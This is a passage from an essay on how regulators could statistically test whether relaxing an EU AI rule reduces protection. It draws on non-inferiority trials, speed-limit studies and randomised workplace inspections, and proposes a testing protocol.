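Incident counts vary by chance even when the underlying risk is constant. The rate after the change divided by the rate before, the *rate ratio*, is 44 ÷ 40 = 1.10. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For counts like these, one calculates it on a logarithmic scale:

ln(1.10) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/44)

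Converted back into ratios, the interval runs from about 0.72 to 1.69, so the risk may have fallen by more than a quarter or risen by about two thirds. "Not significant" means only that the interval includes 1, and an authority can almost guarantee that result by collecting very little data.

Belfast's 20 mph speed limit is a real example, though it tightened a rule rather than loosening one. *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* reports that three years after the lower limit began, collisions had fallen by 15% and the casualty rate by 22%. Neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.31 and p = 0.06, where p is the chance of a difference at least that large if the limit had no effect). These results are consistent with no effect, but also with a useful reduction in injuries. If Belfast later dropped the limit and lost that benefit, a test based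 on equally few casualties could easily miss the loss.

### The non-inferiority test

Drug companies face a similar problem when a new medicine is cheaper or easier to take than the old one and only has to be about as good. They use a *non-inferiority test*, which assumes the new treatment is unacceptably worse unless the data rule that out. The researchers first choose a *margin*, the largest worsening they would accept. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the treatments lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the method to side effects as well as benefits, and the side-effect tests are the closest to testing an AI rule.

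With a margin of 20%, a revised rule passes if the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. The counts in this table are invented.

| Incidents before | Incidents after | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | 1.10 (0.72–1.69) | No significant change | Fails |
| 400 | 410 | 1.03 (0.89–1.18) | No significant change | Passes |
| 400 | 460 | 1.15 (1.01–1.31) | Significant rise | Fails |
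| 4,000 | 4,300 | 1.08 (1.03–1.12) | Significant rise | Passes |

In the last row, the rule passes even though harm has clearly risen, because the rise is smaller than the margin. This makes the test awkward to use in defence of a revision. Recital 2 of the AI Omnibus refers to "not reducing" protection at all, which taken literally means a margin of zero. A revision that changes nothing would almost always fail such a test, however much data the authorities collected, because no finite sample can rule out a tiny increase. A statistical test of the promise must therefore either tolerate some loss or require proof of an improvement.

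### How many incidents the test needs

If the risk hasn't changed and the two periods have equal exposure, the number of incidents needed in each period is roughly:

Incidents = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ (ln(1 + margin))²

The 1.645 gives a rule that raises the risk by the full margin at most a 5% chance of passing. The 0.842 gives a harmless rule an 80% chance of passing, known as 80% power. A margin of 20% requires about 372 incidents in each period. The European Medicines Agency normally allows only a 2.5% chance of a false pass, which requires more incidents.

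| Rise to exclude | Incidents per period, 5% chance of a false pass | Incidents per period, 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,361 | 1,728 |
| 20% | 372 | 472 |
| 50% | 75 | 95 |
| 100% | 26 | 33 |

An authority that sees 40 serious incidents a year would need more than nine years of data on each side of the change to exclude a 20% rise. Few recruitment programs will last that long. The authority could instead combine figures from several countries, or count something more common than serious incidents, such as the wrongful rejections that inspectors find in random audits. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to choose a margin because the data can meet it. If a trial of feasible size can't exclude a relevant difference, the agency wants the researchers to say so.

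Bad measurement is also more dangerous when testing for similarity than when testing for a difference. Sloppy data usually make it harder to prove that a drug works, but they make it easier to prove that two drugs are similar, because errors tend to make the groups look alike. In the same way, poor inspections would help a government that wants its revision to pass. Suppose the true share of wrongful decisions rises from 2% to 3%, an increase of half. If inspectors also mistakenly classify 3% of the sound decisions as wrongful in both periods, they will record about 5% and 6%, an increase of only a fifth.

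### Who should choose the margin

The choice is contentious even in medicine. American regulators distinguish between showing that a new drug beats no treatment and showing that it keeps enough of the old drug's benefit. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the second requirement in the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, calling the choice of how much benefit to preserve "subjective". The final version, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), kept the requirement. EFSPI's concern about subjectivity was reasonable, but its alternative wouldn't work for a revised AI rule that is promised to protect people as well as before, because the new rule could be better than no rule and still protect them less than the old one did.

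For a harm that kills 50 people a year, a margin of 20% means accepting up to ten more deaths a year. For 10,000 wrongful rejections, it means accepting up to 2,000 more. A statistician can say what data would be needed to detect such an increase, but whether it is acceptable is a political choice that no calculation can settle, especially when companies receive the savings and other people bear the risk. Parliament and the Council should set the margin in public, and state it as a number of people, after hearing from those who would bear the risk. The department that proposed the revision is poorly placed to set the margin because it wants the revision to pass.

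Politicians will understandably hate naming the rise in harm they would tolerate, since few would vote for wording that allows ten more deaths. But if they refuse to name a number, the amount of data determines it. With 40 incidents in each period, a test with the usual power can exclude only a rise of about 74%, so anyone who accepts that test implicitly accepts that margin.

The law forbids discrimination altogether, which is a further objection to allowing a margin. But a margin does not make any individual case lawful, and a rejected applicant can still sue. It only sets how much possible worsening the authorities will risk before they restore the old rule. They would also need to test each group separately. If wrongful rejections of minority applicants double from 100 to 200 while those of other applicants stay at 900, the total rises by only 10%, and the rule narrowly passes an overall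 test with a 20% margin.

The European Medicines Agency also does not let a company justify a wider margin by the other advantages it expects its drug to have, such as convenience. The company has to demonstrate those advantages, and the regulator weighs them afterwards. By the same logic, the compliance costs that the Commission expects to save would not justify a wider margin for harm. Legislators could still decide that the savings justify a measured loss of protection, provided they acknowledge it as a loss.

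### When no incidents occur

For rare harms, the count may be zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if there are no events among *n* patients, the upper 95% limit for the risk is about 3/*n*. This *rule of three* works because a risk of 3/*n* would produce no events about 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

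If an AI diagnostic program handles 30,000 patients without causing a death, its true risk could still be as high as one in 10,000. If the old risk was one in 20,000, the risk could have doubled. Similarly, if there used to be about one incident a year, a year without any doesn't rule out a tripling of the rate.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked. If hospitals report only 30% of such deaths, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 10/*n*, or one in 3,000 in the example. The rule also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. A software update can make that assumption false, so the count should restart from zero after a major update.

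### Three ways to isolate the effect of a rule

Data on thousands of incidents can show that harm changed, but not whether the rule caused the change. To measure the rule's effect, researchers need a credible estimate of what would have happened without it.

An *interrupted time series* uses past data to estimate what would have happened without the change. Researchers measure harm every month, fit a trend to the months before the change and extend it. The estimated effect is the gap between the extended trend and the observed figures. *Impact of law enforcement and increased traffic fines policy* uses this design to study road deaths in Iran after fines rose. The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important happened at the same time.

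The start of the high-risk duties in December 2027 could provide such a break and allow a rough estimate of the harm caused by the postponement. Suppose wrongful rejections then fell from 200 to 170 per 10,000 decisions. If employers had made 100,000 decisions a month during the sixteen months of delay, earlier duties might have prevented about 4,800 wrongful rejections. That estimate would probably be too high, because the standards were not ready in August 2026 but may be by the later date. The exemption for systems already on the market would tend to lower the estimate, because it spreads the effect over years and a gradual improvement is hard to distinguish from an ordinary trend.

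In *difference-in-differences*, researchers take the change among people or systems under the rule and subtract the change in a comparison group outside it. In this example, some employers replace an exempt ranking program with one that has to meet the new duties, while others keep the exempt program. The figures are invented.

| Wrongful rejections per 10,000 decisions | 2027 | 2029 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
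| Employers that switch to a covered program | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| Employers that keep an exempt program | 210 | 231 | 1.10 |

Harm fell by 10% where the duties applied but rose by 10% where they didn't, so the better estimate of their effect is 0.90 ÷ 1.10 = 0.82, a reduction of 18%. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a reduction of only 10%. The 18% estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the duties harm would have changed by the same proportion in both groups. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together earlier, but not whether they would have continued to do so. This method also needs more data because it uses four uncertain counts instead of two. Excluding a 20% rise takes about 744 incidents in each cell of the table, four times as many in total as a before-and-after comparison needs.

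Staggered starts let researchers use those who are still waiting as the comparison group. The online petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the gap to estimate the tool's effect. It compared everyone who had access, whether or not they used the tool, with users who were still waiting. AI regulators should likewise compare systems by whether a duty applies to them, because providers that choose to comply are probably more careful in other ways too. *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK* (Kokka, Nightingale and colleagues, 2024) compared seven zones, which got lower speed limits in phases, with paired control zones.

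This design assumes that the starting order is unrelated to how risk was already changing, and that those still waiting don't change their behaviour early. The AI Act leaves eight months between the start for Annex III uses and the start for AI in products, but products such as lifts are a poor comparison for Annex III uses such as recruitment software. Within each category, the duties start on the same day in all 27 EU countries, so the start dates don't allow a comparison between countries. National authorities could create a better experiment by choosing at random which providers to inspect first.

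### How AI breaks the assumptions

Growth in use is the easiest problem to handle, since researchers can measure harm per decision instead of total harm. This adjustment fails if the new users differ from the old ones. When small firms without personnel departments start to use ranking programs, harm per decision may rise even though neither the rule nor the software has changed.

More capable models are harder to adjust for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses this problem for an Indian data law whose main duties begin while companies are adopting generative AI, and recommends comparison with firms that have had the same technology without the same regulation. The recruitment example has no such firms. An employer that switches programs gets a newer model along with the legal duties, while the provider of an exempt program has a reason to leave its design unchanged.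 A better model could therefore account for the entire 18%.

Companies also react before a rule starts. If providers fix their programs in mid-2027, harm falls before the duties begin and the duties appear to achieve nothing. Some companies may instead have stopped preparing in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement, so a baseline from early 2026 could already include part of the loss of protection. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes for explicit references to the AI Act. Model developers mainly document their own work, while applications often offer tools for dealing with the Act. A reference to the law isn't compliance, but dated records like these could help researchers see when preparation began.

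Finally, the comparison group may follow the rule too. The AI Act applies to some companies outside the EU, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) connects this reach with the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond its borders. If an American provider sells one version of its program everywhere, American applicants also benefit from European duties. Comparing the two continents would then show little difference and underestimate the rule's effect. If the EU relaxed the rule, the same error would hide a loss of protection. Researchers can reduce this error by choosing foreign products that aren't sold in the EU, though these may differ in other ways.

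### What happened when American states raised speed limits

In 1974 the United States introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. Congress let states raise it to 65 on rural interstate highways in 1987 and abolished the national limit in 1995. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, studied deaths and injuries in fatal crashes on rural interstates, urban interstates and other roads from 1995 to 2005. They used a statistical model for counts that allowed for differences between groups. They attributed 12,545 deaths over the period, a 3.2% increase in road deaths, to the higher limits.

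One weakness is that every state had raised its speed limit on rural interstates by the end, leaving no unchanged group for comparison. The estimate therefore depends on differences in when states raised their limits and on the model's assumptions about the general trend.

*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019) extended the evidence to 1993–2017. Farmer modelled deaths per mile driven in each state, allowing for the trend over time, unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat-belt use. Each increase of 5 miles per hour in a state's maximum limit was associated with 8.5% more deaths on interstates and freeways (95% interval 5.5% to 11.5%) and 2.8% more on other roads. He estimated 36,760 extra deaths in total. Farmer worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, and he acknowledges that he couldn't account for road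 improvements or safety campaigns.

US road deaths fell from 40,150 in 1993 to 37,133 in 2017, but Farmer estimates that only 35,199 people would have died in 2017 under the old speed limits. Better cars and other improvements made the roads safer overall, so the simple trend hid the harm from the repeal. Better AI models could hide the effect of a weaker rule in the same way.

Other researchers dispute which roads to count. An article in ACCESS Magazine argues that the 65-mile limit reduced deaths across the whole road system, because police no longer had to concentrate on the safest highways and some fast drivers returned to those highways from more dangerous side roads. This serious argument could also apply to AI inspectors if a simpler rule frees them for other work. But Grabowski (2007) looked for such a shift in data from 1982 to 2002 and found very little sign of it, while deaths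 on rural interstates rose by 36–37%. Van Benthem (2015) found 34–60% more fatal accidents on affected western freeways after an increase of 10 miles per hour. Both estimates are much larger than Farmer's, probably in part because Farmer used each state's highest limit and averaged over roads where the limit hadn't changed.

The evidence that higher speed limits increase deaths is fairly strong, although how many they add is uncertain. It doesn't settle what the limit should be. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* objects to Friedman and colleagues' case for lower limits because 77% of deaths occurred at 55 miles per hour or less, and because slower travel and enforcement also have drawbacks.

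### Random inspections in California

Random selection avoids many of these disputes. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had not been chosen. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%.

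The researchers took injury data from insurance claims rather than from the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. Levine (2012) told Congress that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after regulators fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

The title's claim of "no detectable job loss" is also a finding of no significant change, so it needs the same scrutiny as the minister's announcement. The 95% interval for employment runs from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. This excludes all but a very small average loss, so the study is good evidence that inspections didn't destroy many jobs at these firms. The interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss of sales.

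The US Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate, although Levine called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The inspecting agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from and had to find matching firms themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more credible, but the study was not a true experiment.

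The same researchers later obtained the lists for a larger federal programme, covering 13,251 workplaces entered in lotteries between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years (p = 0.07). The reduction was 4% at workplaces that inspectors visited. Inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years, which made the groups more alike. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years.

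Both figures come from the same lotteries, but the later one covers a longer period, and the researchers had also worked on adjusting for visits to the comparison group. Reasonable choices like these can double an estimate, so it matters when researchers make them. Johnson and colleagues published their plan and computer code in July 2015 and a corrected update in January 2016. Before looking at which workplaces had actually been selected, they ran the analysis 500 times on simulated lotteries to find a method that reliably showed no effect when there was none.

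These studies measure the effect of enforcing rules, not of changing them. They also leave out firms that become safer because they fear an inspection. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* examines whether inspections affect neighbouring workplaces and others with the same owner. If those workplaces also become safer, comparing inspected with uninspected sites understates the benefit. An AI authority would face this problem whenever one provider supplies many employers, so it should select providers at random rather than employers.

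### A protocol for an AI rule change

Suppose the EU one day requires providers of ranking programs to test for bias every year, and later wants to make it every two years. Before the change takes effect, legislators could fix five things:

1. **Baseline data.** For at least a year under the old rule, and starting before anyone announces the change, inspectors examine a random sample of decisions. They use the same definition of a wrongful rejection before and after.
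2. **Margin.** Parliament and the Council set the largest acceptable rise, here 20%, for applicants as a whole and for each group the bias tests cover.
3. **Comparison group.** A lottery selects half the providers to switch to the new rule while the other half keep the old one for two more years.
4. **Analysis date.** An independent statistician runs the published analysis once, two years after the switch. Repeated attempts would give a harmful rule more chances to pass by luck. A separate rule allows an earlier stop if harm rises sharply.
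5. **Action after failure.** If the data don't exclude a 20% rise, yearly testing returns automatically for everyone unless Parliament and the Council vote to keep the new rule.

The lottery also saves money. Because chance creates the two groups, the statistician can compare them directly after the change and use the baseline mainly to check that they started out alike. This comparison requires about 372 wrongful rejections in each group. If 2% of decisions are wrongful rejections, inspectors must examine 18,600 decisions per group. In practice they would need more, spread over many providers, because thousands of decisions from one program mostly reveal that program's faults. Separate tests for small minorities would need even larger samples, and for some groups it may be impossible to tell whether protection has fallen.

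Companies could fairly complain that a competitor gets two years of lighter duties by luck, and that a rule which may expire is hard to plan for. For a trivial form, these drawbacks wouldn't be justified. If legislators drop other parts of the scheme, the automatic return to the old rule is the part most worth keeping. Without it, missing data would favour the revision, and a government could protect its reform by failing to measure the results.

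It is too late to set such a protocol for the AI Omnibus, but authorities still have a year before the duties for Annex III uses begin. They could spend 2027 sending pairs of invented applications through ranking programs, which they can do without access to providers' files. If they wait until the duties begin in December, there will be no record of how the programs treated applicants beforehand.
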